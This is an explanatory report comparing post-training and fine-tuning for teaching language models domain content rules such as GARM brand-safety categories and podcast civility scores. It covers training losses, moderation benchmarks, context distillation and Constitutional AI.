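# Aligning general-purpose language models to one domain's content rules: post-training and fine-tuning compared

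## What do post-training and fine-tuning mean here?

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models for general use and build in their own views on acceptable content. Many organisations that want to use the models have narrower rules. For example, an advertiser has a brand-safety standard, which lists the material its adverts must not appear beside, and a discussion forum has civility rules. In this report, a domain's content norms are the rules by which it decides what content is acceptable, and to what degree, and its policy text is the written document that states them.

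There are two broad ways to train a general-purpose model to apply such norms or write within them. One is to include the norms in the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which people usually call post-training. The other is to train the finished assistant further, which people usually call fine-tuning. The two terms overlap a lot, though, and the reason is easier to see after following one model from beginning to end.

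### From raw text to an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published an unusually complete account of how it trained one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the institute released the checkpoint (the saved weights) from each.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, scientific papers and similar material. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor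 of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

In midtraining, which comes next, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then more briefly on long documents. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, by report, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies a working definition because no standard one exists. Here it means training on ordinary documents between pretraining and the assistant stages. The boundary isn't strict, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data into their midtraining mix.

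The assistant stages come next, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given inputs. A template marks which words in each conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant, and the model learns to produce only the assistant's words. Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a score called the reward determines how strongly the training reinforces each one. For Olmo 3, many of those scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) sums up the stages as SFT teaching form, preference tuning teaching taste, and RL with checkable rewards teaching judgment.

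A finished model is one that has been through its developer's own post-training. A finished relative of that Llama model answers the same question about 2006 in two sentences, including Bush's dates in office.

Ettinger and colleagues trained their larger model for about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to reach the end of the long-document stage. The assistant stages took only about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. At their assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, nine days of the whole cluster costs roughly $440,000. Few forums would pay that much to enforce a civility rule, which is a large part of why outsiders usually start from someone else's finished model.

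### Two words that overlap

Fine-tuning is a technique that post-training uses heavily. Lambert lists three methods that make up post-training, and two of them have "fine-tuning" in their names. So the contrast in this report's title can't be between two kinds of mathematics.

The literature uses both terms inconsistently. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) train a finished Qwen model from Alibaba on new tasks, calling the finished model the "base" and their own work post-training. Red Hat, the software company, uses "post-training" for the customisation its customers do themselves, including alignment with brand requirements. Lambert, in one passage, counts midtraining as post-training too. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) complain that "fine-tuning" may mean updating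 all the weights, updating some of them, or training a small add-on such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. They also count prompting as a "post-training technique", although it involves no training.

Underneath the two words sit three separate choices.

Training can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Google recommends that developers using its open Gemma models start from the instruction-tuned version in most cases, because the new model then inherits basic instruction-following and safety behaviour, meaning refusals and cautions. Developers who start from a base model have to build these themselves, but there is less existing behaviour for training to damage. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL directly on their base model, without any SFT, as a research exercise.

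Developers also choose a training signal, which can be demonstrations, preferences or rewards. This choice is independent of the checkpoint, so they can train a base model on demonstrations or a finished model with rewards.

Post-training and fine-tuning also differ in who controls the process. A developer can mix a domain's examples with everything else the model must learn, and can rerun the training if something breaks. An outsider normally has the finished weights, or only paid access to a tuning service, and lacks the original training data. Afdideh and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning another company's model may, depending on context, give the modifier duties like those of a provider. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original training compute, which a civility fine-tune would not come close to using.

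In practice these choices usually occur together, so the two labels are usable. In this report, post-training means all the training stages after pretraining, except midtraining, that turn a base model into a finished model, whether supervised, preference-based or RL. Further fine-tuning means additional training of a finished model on domain material, usually supervised and usually by someone other than its developer. By these definitions, the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues are further fine-tuning, even if the paper uses a different term.

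Some cases are hard to classify. Lambert describes recent recipes in which the developer trains separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and then distils them into one final model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine specialists. If one specialised in advertising standards, its training would look very much like domain fine-tuning, but it would still be post-training because it happens before the finished model exists and the developer controls the whole process.

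### What the two losses reward

The signal is where the mathematics differs. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. (RL texts call $\pi_\theta$ "the policy", which has nothing to do with policy text. Here it is simply the model.) A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For SFT it is

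$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mu$ is whoever or whatever wrote the demonstrations. The policy-gradient loss, which underlies most RL on language models, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

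The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. At each step the trainer samples answers, treats them and their advantages as fixed, and adjusts the weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues identify two differences between these losses. SFT trains on answers from outside the model, while RL trains on answers the current model generates, called on-policy data. RL can also assign a bad answer a negative advantage, so that training lowers its probability.

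Suppose a forum wants civil replies to angry posts. For SFT, its moderators write one good reply to each post, and the model learns to imitate it. For RL, the model drafts eight replies to a post, and a judge gives 1 to the civil ones and 0 to the insulting ones. If five are civil, the average reward is 0.625. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is 0.375 for a civil reply and −0.625 for an insulting one. The update makes the civil replies more likely and the insulting ones less likely. GRPO, an RL method that compares replies within a group this way, also divides by the spread of the rewards. If all eight replies are insulting, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

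The demonstrations used in SFT can teach an answer the model would never have found by itself, which rewards alone can't do. But SFT gives the model no direct information about what was wrong with the answers it would otherwise have given.

SFT and RL are more alike than their formulas suggest. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining, midtraining and SFT all minimise the same loss on different data, and that suitable forms of RL fit this pattern too. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the average reward is not subtracted, failed answers get zero weight, and the update amounts to SFT on the model's own successful answers. Whether RL also trains the model away from bad answers is therefore partly a design choice. The more basic difference is that in RL the model supplies its own training examples.

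Preference training falls in between. One version fits a reward model to the preferences and then runs RL against it. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one (Wang, 2025, *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*). The model therefore learns from bad answers as well as good ones, although the pairs often come from a fixed dataset rather than from the current model.

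Any of these methods moves the model away from where it started, and there is a standard measure of how far. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over answers is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as $q$ gives little probability to answers that $p$ gives often. If a finished model replies civilly half the time and a tuned version does so nine times in ten, the divergence, counting only civil against uncivil, is about 0.51 with the finished model as $p$ and about 0.37 with the tuned one as $p$. Authors differ on which model to use as $p$. Shenfeld and colleagues use the starting model when they study forgetting, the loss of abilities or behaviours the model had before the new training. The penalty that Lambert describes, which many RL recipes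 subtract from the reward to stop the model drifting, uses the model in training.

### Judging content and producing it

An operator may want a model to do either of two jobs in its domain. One is to judge what other people have posted. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models for this at Meta. Their prompt contains an instruction, the policy text and the content under review, such as an account's name, biography and recent posts. The model reasons in writing, then returns a verdict and a probability that the content breaks the rules. The operator chooses how high that probability must be to trigger action.

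The other job is to produce acceptable content. In a sample training item from Google's guidance, a user asks for a script to text an offer of fentanyl to 250,000 phone numbers in the Cincinnati area, and the target answer declines and explains why. The item is also labelled "Dangerous content", but Google marks that label as metadata and keeps it out of the tuning, so the model is trained on the behaviour without being given the rule.

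Training a model with these losses to recognise violations does not guarantee that it will avoid committing them. When the model judges someone else's post, the post is part of $x$ and the part of $y$ that counts is the verdict, so training raises the probability of the right verdict given the post. It does not act directly on the probability that the model will write such a post when a user requests one. Some carry-over is plausible because the model uses the same weights for both tasks, but how much has to be measured.

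The limited evidence points to a real gap between what models recognise as wrong and what they do. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested models with downloadable weights on seven kinds of harm, and counted how often a model clearly identified the harm as wrong and also gave harmful guidance on it. Both happened in 4% of model-scenario pairings for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. The surveillance figure probably overstates the inconsistency, since some of the scenarios concern workplace monitoring, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should refuse. Even so, the difference between domains is hard to dismiss. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reviews earlier work that found a similar pattern in factual questions, ethics and privacy, including models that recognise a detail as private and then leak it.

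Training a model to judge answers can evidently also help it produce them. *CriticGen* (2026) cites LLaVA-Critic-R1, a multimodal model which was trained with RL on data about criticising answers and which was also strong at giving them. Still, a good score for a moderation classifier is only weak evidence of how well a copywriting assistant built the same way would perform.

### The policy text in the prompt

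As a simpler alternative to both post-training and fine-tuning, an organisation can put the policy text in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. The weights do not change, so the model keeps its existing abilities, and the organisation can update the rules by editing the text. However, the model must process that text again with every request.

Google's guidance rates prompting below tuning because prompts typically give less robust control over the output and are easier for users to get round. The guidance gives no figures, and the size of the difference surely depends on the model and on how intricate the rules are. The two options can also be combined. Liu and colleagues keep the policy text in the prompt of the models they train, and other developers train models to apply whatever policy text is supplied at run time.

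Prompting is therefore the baseline that post-training and further fine-tuning both have to beat. A fair comparison gives the unchanged model the full policy text and a competent prompt. If an experiment compares a tuned model with one that wasn't given the rules, the tuned model will very likely do better, but the result won't show whether the training was worth the expense.

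## What do brand-safety and civility rules ask of a model?

Before adapting a model by any method, an organisation needs rules the model can apply. Advertising has very detailed rules, and podcasting has a smaller set about how people talk to and about each other. Both sets differ from the rules AI developers usually write, because much of the content the two industries restrict is legal and some of it is harmless.

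### The GARM grid

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, traces the term's rise to 2017, when The Times of London reported that adverts for large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. Rijo counts more than 250 advertisers that suspended their spending. Two years later the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to write common definitions.

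GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* first appeared in September 2020 with 11 content categories, including terrorism, hate speech, profanity and online piracy. GARM added a twelfth, misinformation, in 2022. Every category has a floor, meaning content that GARM judged unfit for any advertising, and three levels of risk above it, where each advertiser makes its own choice. The industry calls the floor brand safety and the choices above it brand suitability. Two of the categories, slightly condensed, look like this:

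| Level | Death, injury or military conflict | Drugs, tobacco and alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Incitement to violence; graphic depictions of wilful harm; live footage of military action | Promoting or selling illegal drugs; promoting tobacco or alcohol to minors |
| High risk | Depictions of death or injury; insensitive treatment of conflict | Glamorised or gratuitous depictions of illegal drugs |
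| Medium risk | Drama; breaking news and opinion pieces | Drama; breaking news and opinion pieces |
| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment; news features | Educational or scientific treatment; news features |

The bottom two rows barely change from one category to the next. A model therefore has to judge both what the content is about and how it treats that subject.

GARM's wording leaves many cases unclear. Breaking news about a war is medium risk, but live footage of military action falls below the floor, and GARM gives no rule for breaking news that contains such footage, as it often does. The high-risk entry for spam looks like a mistake, because it describes glamorising online piracy and was evidently copied from another row. A human reviewer would probably ignore the error, but a model trained or prompted on the literal text might not.

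An advertiser's own standard is a set of choices on the grid. Number the levels 0 for absent, 1 for low risk, 2 for medium, 3 for high and 4 for the floor. If $r_k(x)$ is the level of content $x$ in category $k$, and $t_k$ is the highest level the advertiser will accept there, then its advert may run beside $x$ when

$$r_k(x) \le t_k \quad \text{for every category } k, \qquad \text{with each } t_k \in \{0,1,2,3\}.$$

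*Explaining brand suitability* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an airline that accepts only low-risk material about death and injury ($t = 1$) but leaves piracy at its loosest setting ($t = 3$). Its adverts can run beside a feature on aviation safety but not beside live footage of a crash.

Four settings in each of 12 categories allow $4^{12}$ standards, or nearly 17 million. Training a separate model for each would be impractical, and this scheme makes it unnecessary because the model estimates the levels $r_k$ and ordinary software compares them with each client's tolerances.

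That works as long as clients agree on the levels, but they may not, since the definitions depend on words such as "insensitive", "irresponsible" and "gratuitous". The categories are also broad. An airline presumably minds plane crashes much more than boxing injuries, but both belong to the same category.

### GARM's end and the argument over viewpoints

GARM closed in August 2024, days after X (formerly Twitter) sued over an alleged illegal boycott. X claimed that advertisers had acted together through GARM to withhold billions of dollars because they disagreed with X's content moderation.

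In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states brought a broader case against the advertising agency groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the big agencies had agreed on a common floor, through GARM and an earlier American trade group, instead of competing to offer better tools. They also alleged that outside ratings firms used the floor's misinformation category to take advertising money away from disfavoured political viewpoints.

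The trade publication PPC Land reports the complaint in detail. The six largest agency groups handled about 52% of US media billings in 2023, so a publisher that fell below a shared brand-safety floor could lose much of its market. GARM's definition of misinformation covers "verifiably false or willfully misleading" content connected to harm. According to the complaint, a GARM leader suggested the words "willfully misleading" to target the conservative site Breitbart.

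GARM, by contrast, presented the framework as a shared vocabulary that each member would adopt in its own operations, and said it aimed to balance responsible speech, public safety and responsible marketing. The framework rates news features as low risk in every category but one. Some people in the industry think the real failure is the opposite one. Benjamin (2026), in *Anonymous group of ad execs asks for intervention on ad industry's funding*, reports a memo's claim that agencies favour social media because it is more profitable for them, and ignore concerns that brands are funding hateful content there.

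The courts have not settled who is right. The three agencies accepted orders without a trial, so no court tested the allegations. A judge dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2026 because X had not shown harm of the kind antitrust law covers. That was not a finding that no boycott took place. X and the WFA settled in July (Claims Journal, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, 2026). In August X was still trying to revive its claims against ten advertisers (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026).

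The evidence is better that brand-safety tools penalise ordinary news. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that 43.99% of the articles with brand-safety ratings on reputable news sites were "unsafe" according to at least one of three providers. The figure may be less bad than it sounds, since three providers that each flagged about 18% of articles independently would produce nearly the same total. Some of the flagged articles may also have been about killings or wars that many advertisers want to avoid. But the ratings were inconsistent even within a single provider, which no choice of standard can justify. The study is evidence that the tools are unreliable and that news sites lose revenue, but not that the tools are biased against conservatives or anyone else.

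### Who sets the standards in 2026

No single body has replaced GARM. The WFA has promised not to restart it or anything similar. After a further case against the agency group Havas, FTC orders now bar all six big groups from agreeing on common brand-safety standards. The complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu did not challenge exclusion lists as such, and an advertiser can still decide for itself where its adverts should not appear.

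According to Rijo, the advertiser currently writes the rules, its agency enters them as settings, and buying software applies them to each available ad slot. Specialist vendors such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Zefr supply the classifications. Large platforms have their own tiers. Google's are Maximum, Moderate and Limited, the last of which removes even moderate profanity in mainstream music videos. Some advertisers publish their own frameworks. The British government's, set out in Government Communications' *SAFER framework for digital brand safety*, includes freedom of speech among its five principles.

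The Media Rating Council is an American industry body that audits measurement services. Its first AI-specific standards are due in draft in early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*.

GARM's grid is still in use, though, even after GARM closed. Days after the closure, WPP's media arm told partners that it would keep to GARM's standards. At least one vendor, the AI company Seekr, still sells a model that returns GARM's risk levels. Seekr also sells a measure of civility.

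### Scoring civility

Seekr developed its Civility Score with Oxford Road, an audio advertising agency. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the severity and frequency of personal attacks, according to AdExchanger's *Seekr's AI-Powered Podcast Rating Tool Encourages Civil Discourse*. In the same article, Oxford Road's chief executive, Dan Granger, complained that under GARM "everything pulls toward keywords", so that a thoughtful discussion of a risky subject is treated no better than a crude one. Granger was promoting a rival product, and his criticism applies more to the tools than to GARM's text, which distinguishes a documentary from a gratuitous depiction.

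Seekr's *GARM is Gone* (2024) argues that how people discuss a topic often matters more than the topic. Seekr's *Full Model Guide (GARM + Civility)* explains how the company turns that idea into labels. Software transcribes an episode, separates the speakers and cuts the text into pieces of roughly 20 to 60 seconds. The model then labels each piece as a severe attack, a non-severe attack or no attack. A severe attack targets someone for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. A non-severe attack is an insult, threat or mockery that doesn't target such a characteristic.

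The model doesn't produce the 0-to-100 score. Seekr keeps that formula to itself and suggests that customers calculate attacks per hour:

$$\text{attack rate} = \frac{n_{\text{general}} + w\, n_{\text{severe}}}{\text{hours}}$$

The two counts cover non-severe and severe attacks, and the weight $w$ might be 1, 2 or 3. In Seekr's worked examples, six general attacks in a three-hour episode give a rate of 2, or "Medium Civility". Six in 1.75 hours give 3.43, or "Low Civility". One severe attack in 45 minutes gives 1.33 with $w = 1$, the lowest rate of the three, but Seekr suggests that a severe attack may put an episode in the bottom band whatever its rate. The customer sets all of these thresholds.

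Because the count is by piece, ten insults count once if a speaker delivers them in one turn, but ten times if the speaker spreads them over ten turns. Seekr warns that badly separated speakers can also inflate the count. Its guide gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well the model finds attacks.

### How these norms differ from general harm rules

An AI developer's content rules are mainly about harm, such as helping someone sell fentanyl. Brand-safety rules can exclude harmless content that those rules would allow, such as cartoons. Zefr treats children's videos as a risk category because alcohol and pharmaceutical brands want to avoid advertising to children, which the law sometimes forbids.

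Civility rules concern how something is said. Two podcasts can argue for the same position on immigration, one by criticising a minister's plan and the other by mocking the minister's face, and only the second contains a personal attack. But a calm interview about a massacre may be civil and still be unsuitable for a holiday company's adverts.

Clients also disagree with each other about which pages are acceptable. Rijo notes that a toy company may reject a page that a games publisher would accept, and both can be right about their own brand. The correct verdict depends on the client as well as the content, so a model can't learn it from the content alone.

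A finished model's safety behaviour therefore only partly prepares it for this work. That behaviour can even interfere, because a moderator has to look at content that a cautious model may refuse to process.

### How well do unadapted models do?

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, published in August 2025, Levi, Levi and colleagues at Zefr gave six multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, a brand-safety task with no training on the domain. They switched off the services' safety filters where they could, so that the filters wouldn't reject the videos.

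The test used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About a third were in English. Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and labelled 823 as risky and 677 as safe.

The researchers turned the rules for each category into yes/no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol. The prompt told the model to act as an expert brand-safety moderator and work step by step, then answer only yes or no. Boolean logic combined the answers, so a single yes to any question about drugs, alcohol or tobacco put the video in that category. (Developers can also use such questions as a training signal, which the next section covers.)

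Precision is the share of flagged videos that truly belong in the category, and recall is the share of videos in the category that the model flags. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
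| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

The best models came within seven points of the human reviewers at 3% to 6% of the cost. Some results were weaker than the average. GPT-4o missed more than a third of the videos about death, injury and conflict (recall 0.64). Visual content also mattered most in that category, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.79 from text alone and 0.91 with the video.

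Many of the errors came from taking words out of context. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama labelled a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug content, and all six models did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The Gemini models labelled adult material about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". The humans also made mistakes. One reviewer left a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter out of the death and injury category, which every model assigned correctly.

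The Boolean rule probably adds false alarms, because each extra question is another chance for a wrong yes. If each of five questions got a wrong yes on 3% of safe videos, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 14% of safe videos.

Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. By their figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash would flag about 960 of the 1,500 videos, and the total cost would be roughly $680. That saves only about 30%, because more than half the videos in this test were risky. An ordinary feed has far fewer violations, so the saving would be larger, although precision would be lower.

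There are several reasons to be cautious about the gap between 0.91 and 0.98. The human score comes from a senior colleague checking a sample of the reviewers' work, while the models were scored against labels set by that same team, so any habit the team shared counted against the models. All the researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety classification and has a commercial interest in the result. The models are also several generations old. The dataset is public, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of late-2026 models, which may well do better.

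The test is also easier than judging brand suitability because it checks only whether alcohol or injury appears in a video, not whether the treatment is gratuitous, dramatic or educational. An F1 of 0.91 is therefore a baseline for recognising topics. It gives little indication of how well a model can judge the way a topic is treated, which GARM's risk levels and civility scores depend on.

### When the rules belong to a community

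Research on online communities comes closer to those judgements. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested models on Wikipedia's rule that articles should keep a neutral point of view. The models detected biased edits with 64% accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. Some flagged too many edits as biased and others too few.

The models did better at rewriting biased passages. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't, including grammar changes unrelated to neutrality. Members of the public who compared the rewrites rated the AI's as more neutral 70% of the time. Whether that counts as success depends on whose judgement defines the norm. A publisher writing for general readers might be delighted with the AI's rewrites, but a Wikipedia editor would think they changed too much. These were 2024 models,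 and the detection score in particular is probably out of date.

*VASTU* (2026) reports that language models still struggle to recognise what online communities value. In its simplest set-up, a model receives a Reddit community's name and description along with one comment, and predicts whether the comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes. This is harder than applying a written rule because the model must judge the community's tastes, which no policy text spells out.

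Past moderation decisions can supply some of what the written rules leave out. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests models with written rules, past decisions, or both. In its Reddit task, the model has to name the community rule that a comment broke, or answer that it broke none.

Even experienced moderators don't always agree on whether a comment breaks the rules. *The Gray Area* (2026) studies their disagreements on Reddit, and gives models a community's name, description and rules along with the comment under review. It tested 11 prompt templates on four open models. Templates that required structured output gave the best scores on three of the four, and the larger models were less sensitive to the choice of template. A poorly chosen prompt can therefore make an unadapted model look worse than it is. When moderators disagree, training on one moderator's decisions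 would teach the model that person's reading of the rules, which the rest of the team may not share.

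## How is a written rule turned into training signal?

A new moderator can read a civility rule and start applying it, but training a model requires example texts, each paired with a target such as a verdict, a reply to imitate or a score. Someone has to convert the policy text into these examples, and each conversion loses part of the rule.

As an invented example, a housing forum has this rule: "Criticise the argument, not the person. You may quote an insult in order to report or discuss it." Here are five comments on a post about rents.

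| | Comment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | These figures are from 2019, so they can't show what rents did last year. | Allowed |
| 2 | Only an idiot would trust these figures. | Breaks the rule |
| 3 | Dana called me "an idiot" for asking about rents. Can a moderator help? | Allowed, because it reports an insult |
| 4 | To quote my grandfather, "you are an idiot". | Breaks the rule, because the quotation is the insult |
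| 5 | You're a landlord, so of course you think rents are fair. | Unclear |

Comment 5 contains no insult, but it goes after the writer's motives and ignores the argument. Some moderators would remove it and others wouldn't.

### Labelled examples

The simplest conversion pairs each comment with a moderator's verdict. One training item looks like this:

> Input: Does this comment break the civility rule? "Only an idiot would trust these figures."
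>
> Target: Yes

SFT then makes "Yes" more probable after that input. The item gives no reason for the answer, so the model has to infer one from many items, and it may infer the wrong one. A model that learns to flag the word "idiot" gets comment 2 right and comment 3 wrong. A model that learns to excuse anything in quotation marks gets comment 3 right and comment 4 wrong. The forum therefore needs examples from both sides of the exception, and a random sample won't include many. If 1% of comments quote an insult, 2,000 random comments will include about 20 that do, and perhaps one or two like comment 4.

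Labels also hide disagreement among moderators. If three of five moderators would remove comment 5, a majority vote labels it "Yes", the same as comment 2. The forum could instead train the model towards a probability of 0.6, which keeps the split but not the reasons for it.

Another option is to throw out disputed items. Kundu, Bai and colleagues did this for one of the tests in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), using only comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed. That makes sense for a test, which needs reliable answers, but in training data it would remove many of the hard cases. If each worker independently had a 70% chance of giving the more common answer, all four would agree on only about a quarter of such items, and those items would look as clear-cut as comment 2.

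### Demonstrations with the rule removed

A model that writes replies needs examples of good replies. Moderators can write them, but it is cheaper to put the rule in a model's prompt, collect its replies, and train a model on those replies with the rule deleted from the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this method, called context distillation. The model prompted with the rule is the teacher and the model being trained is the student, and both can start from the same weights.

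| | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Criticise the argument, not the person. You may quote an insult in order to report or discuss it. Reply to this post: "Rents fell last year. See my chart." | Your chart stops in 2019, so it can't tell us about last year. Do you have newer figures? |
| Training item for the student | Reply to this post: "Rents fell last year. See my chart." | The same reply |

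It may seem simpler to fine-tune the model on the rule itself. The 2021 paper has a neat illustration of why that is different. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't immediately expect 64, because it has learned to produce the list, not to continue from it. Likewise, fine-tuning on the sentence "criticise the argument, not the person" mainly makes the model more likely to write that sentence. (Training on longer documents that explain the rules is a separate technique.)

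The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than a single reply. Write $c$ for the policy text and $\pi_0$ for the teacher. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

which is smallest when the student without the rule behaves like the teacher with it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cheap approximation, which stores only the 50 most probable next tokens at each position.

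In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the reply. The teacher, which has the rule in its context, then assigns probabilities for each token of that reply, and training minimizes the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

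Ye and colleagues used this method to train a system prompt for judging offensive posts and hate speech into three small models. The trained models scored 78% to 83% without the prompt, while the untrained models scored 70% to 75% with it. But the researchers averaged the three checkpoints that did best on the test set, which inflates the trained models' scores.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, ran the same kind of training on the same datasets and averaged the last three checkpoints instead. Their results are less impressive (all figures are percentages):

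| Model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Correct answers that became wrong when the prompt returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 5.5 |

All four distilled models score slightly below the untrained model with its prompt. The test has 498 items, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and no single gap is strong evidence of a difference. Distillation seems to recover most of the improvement from prompting, when prompting helps, without reliably exceeding it.

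The last column matters to operators who train on the rules and also keep them in the prompt. Restoring the prompt turned 5% to 8% of the distilled models' correct answers into incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues reduced this to between 2% and 4% by penalising differences between a model's answers with and without the prompt. They trained each model only once, so the exact figures could change if the training were repeated.

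Neither experiment tests a rule as intricate as the civility rule. The system prompt that Ye and colleagues print includes instructions to consider tone, sarcasm and context, but no definition of hate speech. With a detailed rule, the teacher's own errors become a bigger problem. If it mistakes comment 3 for an insult, the student learns the mistake. The training data may also omit the teacher's reasoning. In one example in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher works step by step, but the training item keeps only its final answer. Once the rule is in the weights, editing the policy text doesn't change the model's behavior until someone trains it again.

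### Constitutional AI

Context distillation trains a model to copy what the teacher does when given the rule. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Anthropic in which a model also uses the rules to criticise and compare answers. Anthropic wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so it wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and trained the model in two phases.

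The first phase produces demonstrations. A model drafts an answer, criticises it according to a principle, and rewrites it. With the civility rule, one pass might look like this:

> Draft: You obviously can't read a chart. Yours stops in 2019.
>
> Critique: "You obviously can't read a chart" insults the writer.
>
> Revision: Your chart stops in 2019, so it doesn't cover last year.

Each training example has the original post as its input and the revision as its target, and leaves out the draft and the critique. Bai and colleagues made four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, drawing a principle at random for each revision. They fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

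The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. In the larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision, while helpfulness scores fell. On a forum, a fourth revision could similarly remove the criticism along with the insult.

In the second phase, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a judge model chooses between them according to a principle. The civility item now becomes:

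> Post: Rents fell last year. See my chart.
>
> Principle: Choose the response that criticises the argument, not the person.
>
> Response A: You obviously can't read a chart. Yours stops in 2019.
>
> Response B: Your chart stops in 2019, so it doesn't cover last year.
>
> Label: B, with probability 0.9

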